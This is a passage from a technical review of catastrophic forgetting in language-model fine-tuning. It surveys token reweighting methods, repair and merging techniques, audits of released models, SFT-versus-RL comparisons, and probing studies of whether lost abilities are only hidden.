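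Diao and colleagues trained every method at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ with batches of 64 for ten epochs, without tuning the rate separately for plain SFT. They then chose the checkpoint with the best average over all the benchmarks. This takes retention into account, but it can't make up for a rate that is too high from the start. Lin and colleagues had found much less forgetting in a Qwen3 model of the same size at a tenth of that rate. EAFT does more than lower the effective learning rate, because AdamW largely cancels any uniform scaling of the loss, so the difference comes from the relative weights of the tokens. But the experiments don't show how much of EAFT's advantage would remain over plain SFT at a lower learning rate.

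Removing confident conflicts altogether can also lower performance. When Diao and colleagues masked the 15% of tokens with the lowest entropy, the smaller Qwen3 model's mathematics score fell to 65.6, below its starting score. They warn against using EAFT to correct a model's factual errors, because it preserves confident errors along with confident knowledge.

### What token weights cannot do

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, point out a limit that these methods share. If w is the weight on a target token, gradient descent on that token's loss moves the logits in the direction

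$$w\,(q - p)$$

where q is the one-hot target and p the model's prediction. No weight used by masking, DFT or EAFT is negative, so each can shrink or enlarge the push towards the target but never reverse it. This is a statement about a single token's loss. Other tokens and other examples can still undo its effect, because they share the same weights.

They propose to correct the update after training instead. Their method, SCALE, first trains a LoRA update ΔW in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then multiplies the update's contribution in each layer by a number λ that depends on the current token:

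$$Wh + \lambda\,\Delta W h$$

A λ of 1 keeps what SFT learned, 0 removes it, a negative value reverses it, and a value above 1 amplifies it. A small network learns to choose λ by making the model's predictions as confident as possible, without using the correct answers.

Li and colleagues show the risk of relying on a model's confidence with an example in which it chooses between a right and a wrong answer. If the model already favours the right answer, raising its confidence strengthens the helpful parts of the update and weakens the harmful ones, but the effect reverses if it favours the wrong answer. Their theorem guarantees improvement only under the assumption that confidence and correctness roughly agree.

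The experiments compare plain LoRA with several reweighting methods on three Qwen base models. Averages for two of these were:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math 7B: mathematics, general | Qwen3 4B: mathematics, general |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0, 39.3 | 22.0, 43.9 |
| Plain LoRA | 21.9, 41.0 | 20.0, 48.2 |
| EAFT | 22.7, 41.7 | 19.8, 48.4 |
| DFT | 37.5, 41.0 | 34.7, 45.6 |
| SCALE | 43.6, 45.4 | 36.6, 48.3 |

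Every method raised the general average above the starting model's, so these runs had no overall forgetting to prevent. But models trained with DFT learned far more mathematics than those trained with plain LoRA, while EAFT made almost no difference. In the experiments by Diao and colleagues, models trained with DFT learned less than those trained with plain SFT. The two groups used different training solutions and learning rates, and one started from base models and the other from instruction-tuned ones, so it is unclear which difference matters.

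SCALE's scores are optimistic because Li and colleagues trained it with 42 different limits on λ and reported the best results on the test benchmarks. Its general average on the 7-billion-weight model is high, but its score on one test of science questions fell from 34.4 to 30.8. The comparison used one learning rate for mathematics, 5 × 10⁻⁴. That rate is at the top of the range that Biderman and colleagues recommend for LoRA, and plain LoRA made the Qwen3 model worse at mathematics, so a poor setting may have hurt the baseline here too.

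### Answering with both models

Some methods are applied after fine-tuning has already caused forgetting. One merges the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the starting model. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, leave both models' weights unchanged and run the models in sequence. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the starting model then receives the question and that answer and writes the final reply. It is instructed to rely on the fine-tuned model's answer unless that answer contains concrete errors.

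They tested 19 pairs of models, with 8 fine-tuned for mathematics, 8 for coding and 3 for estimating the nutritional content of meals. Average scores, in percent, include:

| Test | Starting model | SFT model | Both in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 11.3 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Instruction following (mathematics models) | 71.3 | 52.7 | 69.8 |
| Coding problems | 20.1 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
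| Instruction following (coding models) | 75.0 | 45.1 | 74.8 |
| Mathematics with format rules: correct answers | 40.6 | 65.0 | 64.0 |
| Mathematics with format rules: rules followed | 50.1 | 21.3 | 45.8 |
| Meal questions not in English: reply in the same language | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

The last three rows come from questions that need both old and new abilities. The fine-tuned nutrition models, trained in English, almost never replied in the user's language, but the starting models could use the fine-tuned models' estimates and translate the reply.

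A second attempt at each question does not explain the gain. On the nutrition tasks, Tang, Hua and colleagues also gave each model its own first answer to read. The starting models' estimates stayed poor, and the fine-tuned models still invented nutritional values for messages unrelated to food. A model other than the starting model can also give the final answer. On English meals, Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger commercial model, had an average error of 17.4 on its own, and a small fine-tuned Qwen3 model had 16.5. Gemini's error fell to 14.1 when it read the Qwen3 model's answers.

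The method needs two models and two rounds of generation for every question. It also recovers old abilities by going back to the weights from before fine-tuning, so it works around forgetting more than it prevents it. For sixteen of the fine-tuned models, Tang, Hua and colleagues used released checkpoints without changing them. The results therefore show how much a user can recover from existing models, but they don't compare the method with more careful fine-tuning.

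### Generating a repair

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, add a small correcting network to the fine-tuned model. This side network has about 0.13% as many weights as the model itself. It reads the model's internal activations and adds a correction to the last hidden state before the model computes its output probabilities:

$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

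The gate λ(x) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 on general prompts and towards 0 on prompts from the new task, where the fine-tuned model should answer on its own.

Training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would be slow, so Tang, Wang and colleagues use a second network to generate it. They run 150 general prompts through both the starting model and the fine-tuned one and record the average change in the activations at each layer. The second network takes this "fingerprint" and produces all the weights of the side network in a single pass. They train it on nine models fine-tuned from the same base, each with its own trained side network, and test whether it can repair models fine-tuned on other tasks.

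Fine-tuning on three unseen tasks lowered the average score over 15 general benchmarks from about 63 to about 54 for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights, and the repair raised it to 61.2. For Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights, the average fell from about 57 to about 45, then rose to 51.2 after the repair. The repaired models kept 99.5% of their performance on the new tasks. One Qwen model, fine-tuned to sort voice commands into seven categories, fell from 39.3% to zero on competition mathematics, and the repair brought it back to 35.8%.

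Some of the increase is new learning. The original side networks were trained on labelled examples of general tasks, and the repaired models beat the starting model on several benchmarks. The Qwen model fine-tuned on reading comprehension averaged about 67 after repair, compared with 63 for the starting model. The fingerprints account for less than half of the seven-point improvement. A single side network that applied the same correction to all the Qwen models scored only 2.2 points lower on general tasks.

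All the damaged models were trained with LoRA, so it is unknown how well the method would repair the larger changes of full fine-tuning. Tang, Wang and colleagues compare the method with other ways to prevent or repair forgetting, but not with plain LoRA at a lower learning rate. Several of the models lost all ability to solve mathematics or coding problems after learning a simple classification task, which suggests that gentler training could have avoided much of the damage.

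## Audits of released models

Auditors give the same tests to a released model and to the model it started from. Laboratory experiments on forgetting usually fine-tune a model on one narrow task, or on a few in a row, but developers who release models train them on much broader data, often in several stages, and test them widely first. Audits show what happened to models that people use. However, auditors don't control the training, so they can measure forgetting better than they can explain it.

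### Counting questions instead of comparing averages

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 combinations of model and training with their starting models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. They object to average scores, which treat questions as interchangeable, because knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore counted the questions that went from right to wrong after training (forgetting) and from wrong to right (backward transfer).

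Average accuracy can stay stable even when a model loses many correct answers, because newly correct answers offset the losses. In history, law, psychology and similar subjects, instruction tuning lowered the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 by about one percentage point, but 6.6% of the questions went from right to wrong and 5.7% went from wrong to right.

Guessing inflates both counts. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. Random picks are wrong k − 1 times for every time they are right, so a model with accuracy a gets a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. Some of those answers will be wrong on the next attempt even if the model has forgotten nothing. The estimate of that share, which they subtract from the raw count, is

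$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options. Before training, the model was wrong on 20% of them, so it was right by luck on 20%/3, or about 6.7%. Multiplying this by the later error rate of 0.30 gives a correction of 2 points. If 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, adjusted forgetting is 10 − 2 = 8 points. The paper gives about 6 for this example, which does not follow from its formula. The correction for backward transfer is the same, because swapping the two accuracies leaves the product unchanged.

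The correction may be too small because it applies the average error rate to the lucky guesses. A model that still doesn't know an answer and guesses again will be wrong 75% of the time, which would make the chance term in the example 5 points instead of 2. Real models often repeat their earlier answer, though, so the problem may be smaller in practice. The adjusted counts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-weight model that further reinforcement learning seems to have barely changed, were 1.3% and 1.4%. As a rough estimate, then, about a point in each direction could be noise, and probably more in weaker models.

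### What models lost and gained

Some of the adjusted results, as percentages of questions, were:

| Model | Training | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Instruction tuning | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Instruction tuning | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Instruction tuning | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama, 8 billion | SFT on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 9.3 | 15.4 |
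| s1.1, 7 billion | SFT on a little reasoning data | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| s1.1, 32 billion | SFT on a little reasoning data | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | SFT on a lot of varied reasoning data | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Nemotron code reasoning, 7 billion | SFT on a lot of code reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| OpenMath2, 8 billion | SFT on a lot of mathematics | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Most of these models gained more than they lost, and the two exceptions were trained on narrow data. The largest gains were in mathematics, where instruction tuning changed 16% to 19% of the general Qwen2.5 and Llama models' answers from wrong to right. Part of that gain comes from testing the tuned and base models differently. Harmon and colleagues let the tuned models reason before answering, but on MMLU, which supplied most of the mathematics subjects, the base models were shown some examples and had to answer without reasoning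 first.

Instruction tuning caused the heaviest losses in the groups labelled culture and knowledge, where Llama lost 25.3% and 20.6% of the questions respectively. But the culture group has only two tasks, one on sports and one on recommending films, and the knowledge group includes counting objects and reading comprehension as well as general facts. Llama lost only 7.6% of the questions on history and law and 5.9% of those on science and medicine, which are in two separate groups. The audit is therefore weak evidence that models forget facts more readily than skills.

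Larger models usually forgot less. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, forgetting fell from 8.5% with 3 billion weights to 6.7% with 32 billion. As a share of the answers the starting model seems to have known, it fell from about 17% to 9%. Backward transfer also shrank, from 10.5% to 8.2%, presumably because the larger models had less left to learn.

Harmon and colleagues did not separate SFT from RL because they saw similar forgetting with both. For example, of two models that started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the one trained by SFT on DeepSeek R1's outputs lost 6.0% and gained 10.0%. The other, QwQ, whose developers emphasise RL, lost 5.4% and gained 10.3%.

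### Models specialised in code and mathematics

The audit also covers two specialised families, Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. Their developers continued pretraining a general model on large amounts of text from one domain. The 7-billion-weight coding model lost 7.6% of the questions and gained 6.2%. The mathematics model of the same size lost 12.9% and gained 6.3%. It lost a fifth of the questions in history, law and similar subjects, and did slightly worse even on the audit's multiple-choice mathematics questions.

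Reasoning training on a single domain did more damage. OpenMath2 lost more than half of what its starting model seems to have known, a loss as severe as many in laboratory studies. But some of the apparent forgetting was a formatting problem. The code reasoning models sometimes put their answers inside Python programs, or gave a number when the test required a letter. When Harmon and colleagues removed the worked examples from the prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder, its apparent losses grew much larger, partly because the model added code after its answers.

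### Merging with the starting model

A developer can try to recover lost abilities by averaging the weights of the two models:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

Averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning requires no data or further training. In the two-weight model, the average is (1.3, 0.4), and its predictions on both tasks are exactly halfway between those of the original and fine-tuned models. A deep network's output isn't linear in its weights, so the averaged model's predictions may not fall halfway, and it can be worse than either of the two models.

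Harmon and colleagues got mixed results from merging models. Merging OpenThinker, an earlier version of OpenThinker3, with its starting model slightly improved overall performance. Merging Qwen2.5-Coder with general Qwen2.5 lowered performance, even when the general model made up only a small share of the merge, and merging OpenThinker3 with its starting model often produced repeated words and no final answer. They suggest that the models in these pairs had become too different, and that merging only two models may work less well than merging eight or more, as earlier studies often did. Yong Lin's group had reported in 2024 that merging was the most efficient of several remedies for capability losses caused by training on human preferences. Merging takes little compute, but developers need to test the merged model before relying on it.

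### An audit of reasoning models

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) came to a much harsher conclusion about SFT. They took more than 20 open models with strong mathematical reasoning and tested them on mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as coding and science, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. For each group of tests, they divided the average relative change in score by the relative change in mathematics. A positive result, which they call positive transfer, means the model improved on the other tasks as well.

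All nine SFT models in the main comparison had negative transfer to tasks that need little reasoning, while four of five RL models had positive transfer. But seven of the SFT models started from instruction-tuned models, and all the RL models from base models. OpenThinker2 and SimpleRL, both with 7 billion weights, ended with almost the same score on IFEval, the test of formatting instructions (47.7% and 48.4%). This counts as a large loss for OpenThinker2, whose instruction-tuned starting model scored 80.0%, and a small gain for SimpleRL, whose base model scored 47.4%.

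Relative changes can also make small gains look large. The highest transfer to these tasks, 104.5, came from a 1.5-billion-parameter RL model. Its score rose from 0.3% to 1.3% on questions about a conversation and from 1.1% to 2.1% on detecting invented claims, but fell on the other two tests in the group.

Huan and colleagues also compared RL and SFT from the same starting model, the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 base model. They trained it on 47,000 mathematics problems, either with RL or with SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen3 model. SFT on solutions with long reasoning raised the mathematics average from 27.7% to 49.8%, and RL raised it to 53.8%. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the average fell from 45.7% to 21.1% after SFT and rose to 53.2% after RL. However, the learning rate for SFT was 50 times that for RL, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training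 method.

In one simple task, the models were asked to repeat a request and then write a resignation email. The SFT model produced thousands of tokens of repetitive reasoning about how to begin and never properly completed the task. The RL model repeated the request and wrote the email.

Long reasoning can also lower a score without any change in the weights. In the audit, the released 14-billion-weight Qwen3, which lets users turn reasoning on or off, scored 42.9% on IFEval with reasoning and 90.5% without. A scoring program that counts the reasoning as part of the answer could produce such a gap, and Huan and colleagues do not mention removing the reasoning before scoring. The effect of long reasoning on scores probably explains some of the SFT model's decline, but not all of it, because SFT on solutions without long reasoning also reduced the IFEval score, from 69.2% to 41.4%.

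### Longer training and better solutions

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, repeated the SFT side of this experiment and then changed its conditions. They trained the same Qwen3 base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long, correct solutions, and removed the reasoning from the model's responses before scoring instruction following. After one epoch, mathematics scores had risen greatly, but other scores had risen only slightly or had fallen. When they continued training to eight epochs, several scores outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting level.

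The model's answers became much longer early in training, then shorter as its scores recovered. Answers from early checkpoints often explored unproductive approaches at great length, while those from later checkpoints reached correct results more directly. Temporary damage can therefore look lasting if training stops after one epoch. More training did not always help, and scores fell broadly, including in mathematics, with twice the learning rate, no decay and 16 epochs.

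The solutions in the training data also made a large difference. With the same problems and training settings, the results in percent were:

| Training data | Mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Model's solutions with long reasoning | 95.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
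| Human-written solutions | 74.8 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |

Only the human-written solutions lowered the scores. Ren, Wang and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' poor quality, since many were short and skipped steps. But the human solutions were probably also less similar in style to the model's own writing than those by another Qwen3 model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of poor quality and unfamiliar text. The same objective produced broad gains or broad losses depending on the targets.

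The recovery also depended on the model. After the same training, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights showed little or no gain on any test. A 20-billion-weight InternLM model improved at reasoning but fell from 51.1% to 46.9% on instruction following. Long reasoning also made all three larger models tested less likely to refuse harmful requests.

These experiments show that reasoning SFT can improve abilities outside its domain. They provide less evidence about how well it preserves an assistant's existing skills, because they started from base models, which had fewer polished abilities to lose. Ren, Wang and colleagues also compared SFT with RL on the same problems for the same number of updates, though not with equal computation. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, while results on general tasks were mixed.

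Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, likewise find that the choice of data can close the reasoning gap between SFT and RL. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and averaged its scores on general reasoning tests. RL reached 42.5%, while SFT reached 39.7% on solutions from a larger Qwen3, 42.1% on data from the RL-trained model, and 42.6% on a mixed dataset. These tests do not cover the instruction-following and conversational tasks on which Huan and colleagues found the largest losses.

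### How developers protect earlier abilities

Developers have tried to limit such losses since the first instruction-following assistants. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI built it from GPT-3 with SFT and then RL on human preferences. During the RL stage, the model scored lower than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, a sentence-completion test and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of useful abilities in exchange for behaviour that users prefer.

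To reduce the capability losses, Ouyang and colleagues mixed the RL updates with updates that raised the log-likelihood of pretraining text. This greatly reduced the losses without making people like the answers less. It is an early use of replay in a large assistant, but it is weak evidence about SFT, because they saw the losses during RL and the comparison with GPT-3 also includes the effects of the earlier SFT stage.

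Later recipes also protect the results of earlier post-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that the largest Qwen3 models learned to reason through SFT and then RL, with the SFT stage kept short so that it would not limit what the models could learn from RL. The developers then used SFT again to teach the models to answer without visible reasoning, on data covering coding, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing and many languages. To preserve the models' reasoning ability, they had the RL-trained models solve the problems from the first stage again and mixed the accepted solutions with the new data. This is replay with the models' own outputs. The report describes the mixture only in outline.

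*Jupiter-N Technical Report* gives a more detailed recipe. Locai Labs adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open model with 120 billion weights, to Welsh, to British culture and to using a computer terminal. Two of the nine training datasets were general replay data that Nemotron had generated, and a third came from Nemotron's original post-training data. These three made up about 22% of the samples but only about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal examples were very long. The developers first tested the proportions on a 4-billion-weight model.

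The adapted model improved from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks and from 56.0% to 61.3% on a Welsh knowledge test. Its school mathematics score went from 93.6% to 94.0%, and its instruction-following score stayed at 90.2% with reasoning on. The full-size comparison did not include a model trained without replay, and Locai Labs used LoRA for one epoch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ or less. With training this light, Nemotron might have kept its abilities with less replay or none.

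### Why audits find milder forgetting

Developers choose which models to release. If a fine-tuning run ruins general performance, they can change the settings and try again, and auditors never see the failed run. Audits therefore estimate the forgetting that remains after developers have tried to avoid it. Laboratory experiments are more likely to include the failed runs, since their purpose may be to provoke forgetting or to compare methods at fixed settings.

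Developers also use broader data, which may include mathematics, science and general questions, so a later benchmark can test something the model has just practised. Auditors often cannot check this because the data are secret. In Harmon's audit, models trained only on code or mathematics lost far more than OpenThinker3, which suggests that breadth matters. But these models also differ in their starting points and training settings, so the comparison isn't controlled.

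When a model is trained in several stages, later stages can also hide damage from earlier ones. RL may repair a skill that SFT weakened, or a second round of SFT may restore an answer format that RL disrupted. Comparing only the first and last models shows the combined effect of all the stages. To measure the effect of SFT alone, an auditor needs the checkpoints from immediately before and after that stage, which developers do not always publish.

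The choice of tests also affects how severe the forgetting looks. Both audits compared OpenThinker3 with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model it started from. Harmon and colleagues found slightly more gains than losses on multiple-choice questions. Huan and colleagues found that OpenThinker3's IFEval score fell from 80.0% to 41.4%, and its score for detecting invented claims fell from 64.6% to 0.9%. Random yes-or-no answers would score about 50% on the invented-claims test, so a score near zero suggests that the scoring program could not read most of the answers.

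## Probing studies of whether abilities are lost or only hidden

When a model fails a test that it passed before fine-tuning, the ability may be gone, or the test's prompt may no longer bring it out. An ability is lost if the weights have changed so much that no prompt would make the model use it, and the model would have to relearn it from data. It is hidden if the weights still support it but the usual prompt doesn't bring it out, which researchers call a failure of elicitation. A better prompt or a little training may restore a hidden ability.

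To tell whether an ability is lost or only hidden, researchers try other prompts, retrain the model briefly to see how soon the ability returns, or look for traces of it in the model's internal activations. They often look for these traces with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to extract one piece of information from the activations. If a single prompt restores the ability, the model still had it. Failed prompts are much weaker evidence that the ability is lost, because another prompt might still work.

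### Prompts unlike the fine-tuning data

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's guess about which task it faces. They developed the idea with small transformers that do linear regression. Each prompt lists some inputs x with their outputs w·x, and the model has to infer w from these examples and predict the output for a new input. In pretraining, w sometimes came from a small fixed set of vectors and sometimes could be any vector. The best prediction is then a weighted average:

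$$\hat y = g\,\hat y_{\text{fixed}} + (1-g)\,\hat y_{\text{any}}$$

Here g is the probability, given the examples, that w came from the fixed set. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it did are the prior odds multiplied by how many times more likely the examples are if w came from the fixed set than if it didn't.

Suppose both kinds of prompt were equally common in pretraining, and the examples in one prompt favour "any vector" by 4 to 1. Then g is 0.2, and the model relies mostly on general regression. If fine-tuning on the fixed set raises the prior odds to 19 to 1 in favour of that set, the same examples give a g of 0.83. The model then answers mostly from the fixed set and does badly at general regression, even if the computation for it hasn't changed.

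On this account, a prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should bring the ability back. If the examples favoured "any vector" by 400 to 1, g would be only 0.05, even after fine-tuning. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan made prompts of this kind by multiplying all the outputs by a constant, so that the fixed vectors no longer fitted them, and then divided the model's answer by the same constant. This recovered some of the regression ability. The damage was also worst on tasks close to the fine-tuning data, as the account predicts.

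"Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference" tested whether fine-tuned models kept weakened abilities by translating prompts out of English, the language of most fine-tuning data. The translated prompts recovered some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had weakened, and some of the reasoning ability that fine-tuning on code had weakened. But performance on a translated prompt also depends on how well the model handles the other language, so these results can't show how much of the English ability survives.

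Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Saying*, measured recovery without changing the language. They used LoRA to train the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 base model on medical multiple-choice questions, with the correct option and an explanation as targets. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test with written answers, fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, while the score on the non-medical part of MMLU rose slightly. Joshi and colleagues had also found that accuracy falls more on written answers than on multiple-choice ones. To check that the gap didn't come from testing different facts, Chen, Wang and colleagues put the same TriviaQA facts into both formats. Written accuracy fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed.

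A further test covered 300 questions that the starting model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had not. In 77% of these cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. With four worked examples in the prompt, the fine-tuned model answered 90% of the 300 correctly, so it still had the fact for most of these questions. The multiple-choice result is weaker evidence, because recognising a name among several options is easier than recalling it, and a partly damaged memory might be enough.

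*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the model's performance on earlier tasks returned when it received a correct line of reasoning, or when the prompt included extra text unrelated to the task. Recovery with the unrelated text is better evidence that the ability was still there, because a correct line of reasoning gives away much of the solution.

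### Lost instruction following

After fine-tuning, a model can still know a fact but fail to follow an instruction about it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested the same questions in two forms. In one, the model continues a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is", and is marked correct if "Tokyo" is the most probable of the candidates. In the other, the model sees a numbered list of cities and has to give the number. They trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on six tasks in turn, using LoRA. On general tests, accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points in the numbered form but rose by 1.9 in the sentence-completion form.

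Worked examples in the prompt had helped in the medical study, but they lowered this model's scores after training. Without examples, its average score on four general tests fell from 52.8% before training to 48.7% after. With them, it fell from 54.3% to 26.7%. Perhaps the model had learned to respond to instructions alone, so prompts full of examples had become unfamiliar.

Jiang, Li and colleagues also tried to restore the ability by changing the model's activations. They ran the model on prompts with worked examples and found the ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one) that contributed most to correct answers. They then added up those heads' average outputs to get an "instruction vector" that represents the task. In one test on common-sense questions, adding such a vector to the activations raised accuracy from 24% to 68% with no examples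 in the prompt.

Fine-tuning changed these vectors only slightly, and adding them back restored much of the lost performance. Because each vector is an average over many questions, it can encode the kind of task but not the answer to a particular question. Jiang, Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly adds new patterns that override old skills without erasing them.

*Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on four models, comes to the same view. It also found that some scores recovered during later training on other tasks. Llama 2's score for counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after two tasks, then rose to 122% after two more. This rebound is hard to explain if training had erased the skill, although the model may have relearned some of it from the later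 tasks. Most of these experiments used LoRA, so they are only indirect evidence about full fine-tuning.

### Thin changes over intact abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, fine-tuned all the weights of models small enough for them to analyze the internal computations. They pretrained one transformer to count how often a given letter appears in a string, and the letter was nearly always "a". They then fine-tuned it to count "b" on strings that always contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The transformer seems to have learned to do this by counting "a" and adding one. The researchers call the added step a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that is still there.

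After fine-tuning, the model was bad at counting "a". When Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 neurons, that ability came back and the ability to count "b" declined. They had chosen the neurons whose removal would help most with counting "a", but removing so few is very unlikely to have created the ability. Linear probes could also still decode the number of "a"s from the activations, though they lost some accuracy at the higher of two fine-tuning learning rates, a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth.

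Retraining gave less striking results. The fine-tuned model needed about 3,000 steps to count "a" perfectly again, while a model that had learned to count "b" first and was new to "a" needed 4,500. When "b" had been common in pretraining, the fine-tuned model recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on models that write short children's stories. They trained the models to stop writing plot twists, then to write them again, and compared them with a control model that had never seen stories with twists. A classifier found twists in 12% of the control's stories at the start, 31% after 30 steps of training and 44% after 300. Two of the six fine-tuned models also started at 12%, but they reached 44% and 56% after 30 steps, and 81% and 69% after 300. The percentages are noisy, and one model fell from 88% to 50% between steps 30 and 300, but the fine-tuned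 models clearly relearned twists faster than the control learned them.

### Recovery on facts left out of the retraining

Retraining can restore a score by teaching the material again, so Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested recovery on facts that the retraining left out. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about details such as their birthdays and employers. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

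At many points during this training, Zheng and colleagues copied the model, retrained the copy on half of the old questions for one epoch, and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost the facts in the second half, practice on the first half couldn't have restored them. But accuracy was close to 100% for copies from the first 150 steps, and still 96% for copies from the end of training. They call this spurious forgetting, and argue that the model had kept its knowledge but lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the questions.

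The weight changes support this. The first 150 steps moved the weights within nearly the same subspace as the original question training had, which suggests that they undid that training. Later steps moved the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, especially in the lowest layers. Freezing those layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and replaying 20% of the old questions raised it to 77%. Both figures are well below 96%, so recovering access to the facts afterwards was much easier than keeping it during training.

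In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment but reached a different conclusion. They fine-tuned a model on new invented people, and within a few hundred steps it did far worse on the old ones, before it had learned much about the new. Its attention patterns stayed stable, so attention to the wrong words didn't explain the drop. They saw similar behaviour in a tiny network with no attention, and concluded that new facts corrupt the associations stored in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

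In their experiments, replaying the old biographies partly repaired the damage, but replay shows the model the same facts again, so the recovery could come from either restored access or relearning. Stable attention doesn't show whether the facts were lost either, because a shift in the feed-forward layers could block access to many facts at once and still be easy to reverse. Zheng's test on left-out facts is more direct, and its result suggests that the knowledge was hidden in that setting.

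### Attention heads after SFT and reinforcement learning

If fine-tuning hides abilities without destroying them, many of the model components that produce those abilities should remain. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared how much of this structure survives SFT and RL. They trained the 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 on science questions and looked for the "circuit" each resulting model used, meaning the attention heads that mattered for its answers.

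To find a circuit, they paired each chemistry question with an altered version, for example one about a different molecule. They then replaced some heads' activations on the original question with those from the altered one. An algorithm looked for a small set of heads whose replacement would switch the model to the altered question's answer. It minimised

$$-\log P(y_{\text{target}}) + \lambda\sum_h m_h$$

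where m_h is close to 1 if the search replaces head h and close to 0 if it doesn't, and λ penalises large circuits.

The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, about 52% of all the heads in the model. The SFT circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of those in the starting circuit, while the RL circuit had about 296 and included 68%. In the runs with the highest scores on the new task, the SFT circuit included 59.0% of the starting circuit's heads after two epochs, and the RL circuit included 72.5%.

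Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because each circuit covers about half the model. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit on average, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The SFT circuit's overlap was therefore only 6 points above chance, and the RL circuit's was 17 points above. Rojas Nunez and colleagues do not report how closely two searches of the same model would agree, so part of the apparent disruption may be noise in the search.

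The design also limits what the comparison can show about forgetting. The researchers produced the RL model by training the SFT model further, so the comparison shows the effect of adding RL after SFT, not of replacing SFT with RL. They identified the circuits using chemistry questions from the new task. A model could answer those with different heads and still use its old heads for common sense or coding. They say that the RL model kept more of its prior capabilities, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger than the SFT model's. That would be an exception to the KL law in *RL's Razor*, but the evidence comes from one small model and one new task.

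### Suppression first, loss later

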